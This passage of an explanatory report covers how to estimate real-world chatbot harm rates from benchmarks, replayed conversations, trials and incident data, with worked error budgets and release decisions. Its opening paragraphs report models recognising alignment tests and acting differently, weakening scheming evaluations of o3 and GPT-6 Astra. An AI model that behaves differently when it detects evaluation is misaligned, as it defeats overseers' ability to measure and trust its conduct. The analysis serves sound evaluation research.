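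The 5% and 10% are invented. The size of the real effect is uncertain, but there is evidence that it exists. In the OpenAI study, monitors judged that awareness of testing influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) conclude that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, citing work by Redwood Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by OpenAI on its model o3. Schoen works at Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, so their paper is only partly independent of OpenAI.

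Other evaluators have had to discount their own results. OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautioned that some of the improvement may come from the model's growing ability to recognise tests. Transformer, a news site about AI, reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor, and that Apollo Research concluded this made its tests of the model "somewhat useless". These results come from tests for deception and similar behaviour, so they do not establish how much recognising a test changes the rate of ordinary harmful replies. To measure that, a developer would have to give the model the same requests with and without the cues that mark a test.

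### Later forecasts

OpenAI has begun to publish simulations in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It predicts that, compared with GPT-5.5, sexual content will rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both figures in each comparison come from simulations, so errors that affect the two models equally cancel. OpenAI called a change significant at a threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so with ten kinds of content it would flag one change by chance on average.

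The replay had improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold, mostly consistent with counting noise. But the company could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The rates in the new card are also hard to compare with those in the earlier study. GPT-5.4 gave 5.2 bad mental-health responses per 100,000 in real use, while the card's simulation of GPT-5.5 gives about 30. The gap may come from a real difference between the models or from a change in measurement. A developer can keep a forecast checkable only by preserving the grader and software that produced it, even after building better ones.

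OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result compares two models on the same tasks, and the rate of such flags among outside users could be quite different.

No other developer appears to have published a replication. The evidence that replayed conversations predict real rates therefore comes from one company's models, traffic and graders. GPT-5.4 is apparently the only release for which that company fixed its forecasts before seeing the real rates and then compared the two.

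## Converting harmful outputs into harm done

Even a perfect forecast of how often a chatbot gives harmful replies would leave open how much injury they cause. Many readers ignore a dangerous answer, and some who follow it would have found the same advice elsewhere. For a block of $N$ uses, the expected harm is

$$H = N\times h\times a\times d\,.$$

Here $h$ is the harm rate and $a$ is the share of harmful outputs that somebody acts on. The last factor, $d$, is the average damage from each output acted on, compared with what would have happened without that output. It replaces the severity weights used earlier to define the block average. A benchmark gives evidence only about $h$.

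Suppose the chatbot gives a million replies in a month and 0.63% of them, or 6,300, contain bad financial advice. Users act on 2% of these, or 126, and lose an average of $500 each time. Without the chatbot, the same people would have followed similar advice from a website and lost an average of $400. The chatbot therefore adds $100 in losses per case, or $12,600 in total. A developer who didn't subtract the losses that would have happened anyway would report $63,000.

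### Choosing the baseline

Philosophers and lawyers call this kind of comparison counterfactual harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) turns the idea into a formula. It starts from the most widely accepted definition, which is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. It then compares the action with a default action, which the evaluator has to name, instead of with no action. The natural default is a placebo for a medicine and standard clinical practice for a negligent medical decision.

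The baseline for a chatbot could be a search engine, a refusal, the previous model or a competitor's product. A regulator deciding whether to allow chatbots at all needs to compare them with a world without chatbots. A developer deciding whether to ship an update needs to compare it with the previous model, and if that model gave the same bad advice equally often, the update adds no harm. The choice of baseline matters most when many products share a flaw. If ten rival chatbots all give the same poison recipe, each adds almost no harm relative to the other nine, but the ten together may add a lot.

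### When the factors are correlated

The formula invites a developer to estimate each factor separately and multiply the averages. That fails if the people who receive harmful replies are also the people most likely to act on them or to suffer badly. Suppose 1% of the month's uses come from vulnerable people:

| Group | Uses | Harm rate | Share acted on | Added damage per case | Total added damage |
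|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 990,000 | 0.5% | 1% | $100 | $4,950 |
| Vulnerable users | 10,000 | 5% | 20% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Sum of the two groups | 1,000,000 | | | | $104,950 |
| Product of the averages | 1,000,000 | 0.545% | 1.19% | $109 | $7,070 |

Multiplying the overall averages gives a total about 15 times too low. The formula is exact only if each factor is an average over the cases that reached that step. Users act on 2.74% of the 5,450 harmful replies, compared with 1.19% overall, and the average damage in those cases is $702, compared with $109 overall. A study of ordinary volunteers would therefore give the wrong action rate $a$ and average damage $d$, even if the sample were representative.

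Real conversations show a correlation of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion, and rated each user's vulnerability from none to severe. More vulnerable users had more conversations with this potential for harm. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with more vulnerable users also more often showed signs of actual harm, such as the user acting on a false belief. So both $h$ and $a$ rose with vulnerability.

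The size of the correlation is less certain, because a Claude model rated both vulnerability and harm from the same transcripts. Distressed language in a transcript could raise both ratings.

### The biology trial

Randomised trials can measure $a$ and $d$ together by giving some people a chatbot and others the default. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. Language models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, raising fears that they could help an amateur make a virus.

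The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that model reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

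Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. Models that did better than experts on written benchmarks gave novices no visible advantage in completing the sequence. This suggests that the benchmarks overstated the danger, but the interval is too wide to establish it.

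The trial had so little power because its designers had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and far fewer people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the 6.6% completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula for a one-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 320 people in each group.

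The group with models did slightly better on less demanding outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). That group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). These figures are compatible with a modest benefit that the main comparison could not detect.

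The result also doesn't cover every step from a model's reply to an injury. Participants did not have to obtain materials or equip a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

### Expert estimates of the missing factors

No trial exists for most harms, so evaluators ask experts instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides an attack into factors such as the number of attempts, the chance that each tactic succeeds and the damage from a success. Experts estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then estimate how much a model with given benchmark results would change them. A simulation draws values from the experts' distributions and combines them into a distribution for the total risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark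 Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop that tried one step of this method, converting scores on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench into probabilities, and calls the result preliminary.

The biology trial is a rare chance to check such judgements against results. Before seeing the results, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast that models would more than double the completion rate, from 12% to 27%. Both figures were too high. A simulation carries each expert's stated uncertainty through to the total, but it can't correct an error that the experts share.

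### Members of the public asking for medical advice

For medical advice, the gap between test scores and use has the opposite effect. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. Each group gave 600 answers.

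The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the full description directly. In conversation with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, because people often left out symptoms. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The success rate therefore fell by roughly a quarter from direct testing to conversation, then by about half from conversation to final answer. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models.

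The models alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time. Participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. With 600 answers per group, the 95% margin on a difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a change of a few points, which would affect a lot of people among millions of users.

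Standard substitutes for human participants did not predict these failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had language models play the patients. Simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, but their scores on the ten scenarios had no relationship to those of real people. Their scores for deciding what to do were weakly related to real people's scores. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real users of GPT-4o scored about 3 points higher.

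In both trials, people got less from the models than test scores suggested. The benchmark therefore overstates harm when the task is making a virus, but a high score makes the product look safer than it is when the task is deciding whether to call an ambulance. A developer can't apply one discount to all benchmark scores, because the direction of the correction depends on whether the user's success would be harmful or beneficial.

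The medical trial used models from 2024. Its cases were invented, so nobody was ill, frightened or injured by waiting. It also measured only net effects. If 43% of people would choose correctly with a chatbot and 43% without one, the chatbot may have changed nobody's choice, or it may have misled all of the 43% who would otherwise have been right and led a different 43% to the correct choice. Under the counterfactual definition, the chatbot does a great deal of harm in the second scenario and none in the first. A trial cannot distinguish these scenarios when each person chooses only with the chatbot or only without it.

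### Scores and outcomes in education

A proxy can also fail after passing a check against human experts. *Knowledge without Wisdom* had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons for pupils aged about nine to eleven. It compared the ratings with those of trained observers, and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned beyond what their earlier results predicted. Models whose ratings agreed more with the observers' did not agree more with the learning gains, and in many cases the ratings of these models were more negatively related to the gains. Weighting the models by their scores on a benchmark of teaching knowledge, or counting only unanimous verdicts, often made the relationship worse.

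The benchmark scores therefore overstated the models' usefulness, and a school that used these ratings to choose teaching methods might have favoured lessons from which pupils learned less. That harm is hypothetical, because no pupil or teacher used a model in the study. Estimates of teachers' effects on learning are also noisy, and each model received only part of a lesson, as text.

Trials with people remain scarce, although NIST now includes them in a pilot programme called ARIA. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme supplements ordinary model tests and red-teaming with field tests in which people use a system in realistic scenarios.

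### A few events can dominate the average

Even with good data on who acts on harmful replies, the average damage $d$ can be very hard to estimate. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 cases cost $100 each and one costs $1 million. The true mean is $1,100. An evaluator who investigates 500 random cases will probably get one of these results:

| Million-dollar cases in the sample | Probability | Sample mean | Standard error |
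|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | $100 | $0 |
| 1 | 30% | $2,100 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 8% | $4,100 | $2,800 |

No sample of this size can have a mean close to $1,100. The most likely sample mean is one-eleventh of the true mean, with a standard error of zero. The error bar is widest when the sample contains the large losses that the evaluator needs to know about. This is the rare-event problem described earlier, except that the developer may have thousands of harmful cases and still lack the few with very large losses.

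Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of losses above $x$ is $(x_0/x)^\alpha$, where $x_0$ is the smallest loss. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is not, so the usual standard error remains unreliable even in large samples.

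With $\alpha=1.2$, the mean is six times the smallest loss, and the largest 1% of losses account for 46% of the expected total. Halving the typical error of the sample mean takes about 64 times as many cases, instead of the usual four. Fitting the distribution still leaves the mean highly uncertain. An estimate of $\alpha=1.2$ from 100 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.44, and the corresponding means range from 3.3 times the smallest loss to infinity.

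Real losses have an upper limit, so their mean is finite, but it may depend heavily on that limit. If $\alpha=1$ and the largest possible loss is 1,000 times the smallest, the mean is 7.9 times the smallest. Raising the limit to a million times the smallest loss raises the mean to 14.8 times. Little public data exists on whether losses from chatbot replies follow such a distribution, so a developer should show how the estimate changes with the assumed tail.

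### Incident reports

Databases of news reports and court cases are the main public record of actual injuries. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

$$\text{incidents recorded} = \text{uses}\times\text{harm per use}\times\text{chance of a report}\,.$$

If use doubles and the chance that an incident is reported rises by half, the number of reported incidents triples even if harm per use stays the same. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore borrows from epidemiology and estimates trends in harm and exposure separately. Comparing two years removes any reporting bias that stayed constant between them, but it also compounds the uncertainty in each year's estimates. If each year's harm is known within a factor of 3 and each year's use within a factor of 1.5, with independent errors, the change in harm per use is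 known only within a factor of about 5.

Their case study shows how unstable the counts are. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. For 2024 they found two entries, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the 12 concern individual cases, so the other six must account for nearly all of those conversations. Three of these are safety tests and three are broad accounts, including a statement by OpenAI about its users. The jump from 2 to at least 10,014 reflects what was published rather than a 5,000-fold rise in harm.

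Some harms are also more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares incidents with companies' risk disclosures, adds that large AI companies are over-represented. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. Over time, rising public attention increases reporting, while familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, suspects, without measuring it, that growing under-reporting is by far the stronger effect.

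New laws will only partly fill the gap. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and neither requires the reports to be made public.

Incident reports are more useful for finding steps that the formula leaves out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Harm appeared more often alongside misuse, poor oversight or an unsuitable setting than alongside a defect in the model. In one case near Baltimore, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The model's error was ordinary, and the damage came from a procedure in which nobody checked the alarm first. In a Spanish town, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of classmates, who had never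 used the app themselves.

Another case concerned a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. A benchmark that grades replies one at a time could record $h=0$, and the estimated harm would still be zero after multiplying by $a$ and $d$. The researchers treat their findings about causes as provisional, because two people coding the same incident often disagreed about what had failed. They also caution that when a report describes both a failure and a harm, this does not prove that one caused the other.

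### Studies of use

Studies of company logs have the denominator that incident databases lack. In the Claude data, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, and signs of actual distortion in 0.048%. They looked for signs of actual harm in moderate cases too, so the ratio of the two figures, 63%, is not the share of severe cases that led to harm. They also found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations.

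The researchers regard these figures as likely lower bounds, since someone who sends a message drafted by a chatbot and regrets it may never return to say so. Their first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and excluded users with malicious intent, so the rates leave out harm to third parties from deliberate misuse. Complaints would not have revealed the missing harm, since in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average.

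### Reporting rates by level of severity

Two products can have the same average harm but need different remedies. Suppose one chatbot causes 1,000 minor harms per million uses, each with a severity of 1 unit, and another causes one disaster per million uses, with a severity of 1,000 units. Both average 0.001 units of harm per use. In a random sample of 100,000 uses, an evaluator would find about 100 minor harms, enough to estimate their rate within about 20%. A sample of the same size would miss the disaster 90% of the time, making the second chatbot appear harmless.

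Evaluators could report separate rates for minor, serious and catastrophic harm, with a narrow interval for minor harm and only an upper limit for catastrophic harm. In a single average, the uncertainty about catastrophes would either dominate the result or be hidden. Separate rates would also let readers apply their own weights if they disagree about how many insults are as bad as one poisoning.

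Reporting harm by level has drawbacks too. Someone choosing between two products still has to trade off minor harms against grave ones, and without published weights will do so by instinct. Graders can also assign cases to the wrong level. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. If moderate cases far outnumber severe ones, misrating even a small share of them as severe would inflate the severe rate, as false alarms do for any rare harm. A developer who reports levels should therefore have people recheck the cases rated most severe. Any weighted average should appear beside the separate rates, along with its weights and the largest loss it assumes.

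## Combining the errors into one interval and reporting it

Suppose the chatbot's developer wants to forecast how often a new version will harass users after its release. It replays 100,000 recent user messages, and the grader flags 40 of the new replies. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 29 to 55 per 100,000. The grader, the replay software and changes in what users ask also add error to the forecast. Before combining these errors, the developer has to find out which ones its figures already include.

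### The error budget

An error budget lists each source of error once:

| Source of error | Variance or bias | How to estimate it | Do more items reduce it? | Figure that may already include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items or messages | Variance | Number of harmful replies, or clustered standard error | Yes | Forecast error measured on past releases |
| Randomness of replies | Variance | Several replies per item | Yes | Standard error across items |
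| Grader | Variance between graders; bias if they share a fault | Crossed pilot; human labels | No | None, if the same grader labelled both forecasts and outcomes |
| Test set-up | Variance if real use varies in the same way; otherwise bias | Crossed pilot; replay of a model's own conversations | No | Forecast error |
| Change in traffic | Bias | Replay of old and new conversations | No | Forecast error, if the change resembles past ones |
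| Traffic missing from the test | Bias | Assumed range | No | None |
| Model's recognition of the test | Bias | Same requests with and without test cues | No | Forecast error, if past replays had the same problem |

The last column helps prevent double counting. When OpenAI replayed conversations to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of nine kinds of disallowed content, the root mean square log error was 0.53. This figure compares final forecasts with real rates, so it already includes sampling error, faults in the replay and changes in traffic. It leaves out the grader's errors because the same grader labelled the replayed and real replies.

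With 40 flagged replies, the sampling error is about 1/√40, or 0.16, on the log scale. The 0.53 already includes sampling error, so adding the 0.16 would count it twice, though this would change the total only slightly. With only four flagged replies, the sampling error is 0.5, and 0.53 is too small to cover both that and the other errors. The developer can replace the study's sampling error with its own. If OpenAI's simulation drew about 200,000 replies, the study's sampling error was about 0.30. Because the errors add as squares, removing 0.30 from 0.53 leaves 0.44 for everything else. Combining 0.44 with the developer's sampling error gives 0.46 for 40 flagged replies and 0.66 for four.

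### Adding, multiplying and simulating

When errors are independent and each shifts the result by some number of points, their variances add in the original units. This was the case for the 7.6% benchmark score, where the grader and set-up terms were in squared percentage points.

Errors in rare-harm forecasts usually multiply the rate, so their variances add on the log scale. The grader correction is an example:

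$$\text{harm rate}=\text{flagged rate}\times\frac{\text{share of flags that are correct}}{\text{share of harmful replies caught}}\,.$$

Suppose reviewers confirm 24 of the 40 flagged replies, and the grader catches 9 of 15 harmful replies that people found independently in similar traffic. Both shares are 60%, so the estimate stays at 40 per 100,000. The log of a share estimated from $k$ successes has a variance of about $(1-\text{share})/k$, so the grader adds a standard error of √(0.4/24 + 0.4/9), or 0.25, on the log scale.

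Simulation is better when counts are small or the calculation mixes sums and products. The developer draws a flagged rate, the two shares and a forecast error from their distributions, combines them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Simulation can also produce an interval for a total, which depends on how the errors are related. If two kinds of harm each have a forecast of 40 and a combined log error of 0.59, the interval for their total is about 25 to 252 when the errors are identical and about 37 to 200 when they are independent.

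None of these methods works well when the count is zero. Williams and colleagues add 0.5 to every count so that they can take logarithms, so a count of zero harmful replies in 100,000 becomes 0.5. But for such a harm, the developer should report an upper limit instead of an interval around 0.5.

### The worked interval

Combining the forecast error with the grader error gives

$$s=\sqrt{0.53^2+0.25^2}=0.586\;,\qquad 40\times e^{\pm1.96\,s}=13\text{ to }126\text{ per }100{,}000\,.$$

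The same relative error on the ordinary scale would give an interval of −6 to 86, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out high ones. The log-scale interval is lopsided, so the mean of the distribution is about 47, and a developer estimating the expected number of harmful replies should use 47 instead of 40.

Replaying an unlimited number of messages would only narrow the interval to between 13 and 121, because sampling error makes up 7% of the total variance. The grader accounts for 18% and the rest of the forecast error for 75%.

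These inputs are illustrative. The 0.53 comes from one release by one company, and the grader's results are invented. By the published rates, the corresponding error in the retrospective simulations was 0.43 for GPT-5.1 and 0.83 for GPT-5.2. The interval changes as follows:

| Log forecast error | Grader error 0.1 | Grader error 0.25 | Grader error 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 (GPT-5.1) | 17–95 | 15–106 | 11–146 |
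| 0.53 (GPT-5.4) | 14–115 | 13–126 | 10–167 |
| 0.83 (GPT-5.2) | 8–206 | 7–219 | 6–267 |

Nine errors are also too few to estimate a spread well. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the multiplier from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, widens the main interval to about 11 to 151.

Part of the 0.53 is probably bias. On the log scale, forecasts were too low by an average of 0.28 for GPT-5.1, 0.35 for GPT-5.2 and 0.29 for the nine GPT-5.4 forecasts. Real rates were typically about 1.36 times the forecast across the three releases. Williams and colleagues also suspect a fixed bias in their method. Correcting for it would raise the developer's estimate from 40 to 54. The 27 errors have a standard deviation of 0.54 around their average, so the corrected interval is about 17 to 175. But OpenAI has since changed its replay software, which may have removed the bias, so a developer who applies the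 correction should publish both intervals.

### Biases to show as scenarios

The replay may also leave out some of the traffic. Suppose that temporary chats and conversations with attached files, which OpenAI's study excluded, make up 20% of the chatbot's real use. Nobody has measured the harm rate there, so the developer can only show what different assumptions imply:

| Harm rate in the missing 20%, relative to the rest | Estimate for all traffic | Interval |
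|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 | 13–126 |
| 3 times as high | 56 | 18–177 |
| 10 times as high | 112 | 36–353 |

Separate scenarios let readers who know more about temporary chats choose the row they believe. If the developer instead guessed a standard deviation for the error from missing traffic and added it to the others, the estimate would stay at 40, which would imply that the missing traffic is equally likely to be safer or more dangerous. A standard deviation would also suggest that the error varies from one forecast to the next, when the same gap would affect every forecast in the same direction.

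### Which measurement to make next

The budget also shows where extra effort would help most. The table assumes that the estimate stays at 40 after each measurement:

| Extra measurement | Combined log error | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 13–126 |
| Unlimited replayed messages | 0.56 | 13–121 |
| Enough human labels to know the grader's error rates exactly | 0.53 | 14–113 |
| A replay with half the forecast error | 0.36 | 20–82 |
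| 100,000 real replies after release, with the same grader | 0.30 | 22–71 |
| The same real replies, with the grader's error rates known exactly | 0.16 | 29–55 |

Before release, improving the replay narrows the interval most. The developer can test improvements by replaying conversations from the current model, whose real rates it knows. After release, real traffic removes the forecast error, and the grader becomes the largest remaining source of error.

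### What to report

A reader needs enough information to rebuild the interval and check it later. For the example, a report might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of all replies, from day 7 to day 21 after release, that trained reviewers would call harassment |
| Traffic source | Random user messages from last month; the new model writes one reply to each |
| Items and events | 100,000 messages, 40 flagged replies |
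| Grader accuracy | 24 of 40 flags correct; 9 of 15 known harmful replies caught; model version and instructions |
| Set-up variation | Live product's settings; log forecast error of 0.53 borrowed from another company's release |
| Coverage gaps | Temporary chats and attached files, 20% of use; three scenarios |
| Forecast | 40 per 100,000, 95% interval 13 to 126 if the missing traffic is similar |
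| Date of checking | Day 22, with the same grader and instructions |

Williams and colleagues fixed days 7 to 21 in advance as the window for GPT-5.4, which prevents a developer from choosing a favourable fortnight afterwards.

Official guidance covers parts of this list. The latest version of NIST AI 800-2, the US guide to automated benchmarks, appears to be the January 2026 draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has sections on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

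*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and make test conditions resemble real use where practical. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that results carry over to real conditions. However, the guide excludes interpreting results and testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, both of which are necessary for estimating average harm.

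NIST has begun to address real-world effects in other drafts. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing assessments of impact and outcomes. In November, NIST opened another draft for comment, on uplift, the extent to which AI improves people's ability to carry out a task (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

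System cards vary in what they report. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 omitted the number of harmful responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card gives scores on difficult prompts, and its GPT-5.6 card adds simulated rates for ordinary traffic. Even scores from the same company may not be comparable. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's benchmark scores because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing that model's card. A reader who compared the original card with a later model's card would have attributed some of the effect of the new graders to a difference between the models.

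### Spotting an interval that is too narrow

For a rare harm with $k$ independent events, sampling error alone makes the upper end of a 95% interval about $e^{3.92/\sqrt{k}}$ times the lower end. This ratio is 3.5 for 10 events, 1.9 for 40 and 1.5 for 100. If a published interval has about this ratio, it includes only sampling error. If the ratio is smaller, the developer may have shown one standard error instead of a 95% interval, or counted repeated replies to the same prompt as independent.

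Readers can also use the description of the test to judge which errors an interval leaves out. If the test used only one grader and one set-up, the scores cannot show how much the choice of either affects the results, so any allowance for those choices must come from other evidence. An interval that keeps shrinking towards zero width as the developer adds items must leave out every error that more items cannot reduce.

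The best check is to count how often earlier intervals contained the real rate. If OpenAI drew about 200,000 simulated replies for GPT-5.4, intervals based only on sampling error in the forecasts and the real rates would have contained the real rate for 11 or 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, when they should have contained it for 19. The count is 11 or 12 because extremism falls almost exactly on the edge of its interval. Intervals based on a log error of 0.53 would have contained the real rate for 17. Nine of the 20 kinds were used to set that figure, so this partly tests the figure on its own data, but intervals of the same width would also have contained the real rate for 16 of the 18 published forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

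### Deciding with a wide interval

A manager might object that an interval of 13 to 126 is useless, because it allows for rates that differ tenfold. Whether that matters depends on the decision. Suppose the company will not knowingly release a version whose harassment rate exceeds some limit. If the log errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of exceeding different limits are:

| Limit per 100,000 | Chance of exceeding it, sampling error only | Chance of exceeding it, forecast and grader errors included |
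|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 69% |
| 50 | 8% | 35% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 6% |
| 200 | Practically zero | 0.3% |

Let $L$ be the cost of releasing a version that exceeds the limit, $D$ the cost of delaying one that doesn't, and $p$ the chance that this version exceeds it. Releasing has the lower expected cost if $pL<(1-p)D$, or

$$p<\frac{D}{L+D}\,.$$

If a bad release does nine times as much damage as a needless delay, the company should release only when $p$ is below 10%. With a limit of 100 or 200 it should release, and with a limit of 30 it should delay, whichever interval it uses, so the wide interval is good enough for these decisions. With a limit of 50, $p$ is below 10% under the narrow interval but not under the wide one, so a manager who chose the narrow interval because it looks more precise would wrongly release.

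When the limit falls well inside the interval, the company can look for a measurement that might change the decision. It could give the new version to a small share of users and grade 100,000 of the replies they receive. If the grader again flags 40, the chance of exceeding 50 falls from 35% to 23%, which is still too high for release. If the company also determines the grader's error rates exactly and the estimate stays at 40, the chance falls to 8%, and a full release becomes the better choice.

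Very small probabilities in such a table are not very reliable. A limit of 200 is five times the forecast, and under the normal distribution the chance of an error that large is 0.3%. Among the 38 forecasts for which OpenAI's study tabulates both rates, one (nearly 3%) was too low by more than a factor of five. If exceeding the limit would be 100 times as bad as a delay, the company should release only when the chance is below about 1%, so it should release if the chance is 0.3% but not if it is nearly 3%.

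For very rare harms, the company can work out before testing whether any likely result would change its decision. Suppose it believes there is a 20% chance that a version gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 replies, and an 80% chance that the rate is half that. By the formulas in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a test on 520 independent prompts lowers the 20% only to 19.6% if it finds no harmful replies, and raises it to 33% if it finds one. Under the 10% rule, the company would delay the release either way. It would need about 16,200 independent prompts with no harmful replies to lower the chance to 10%.
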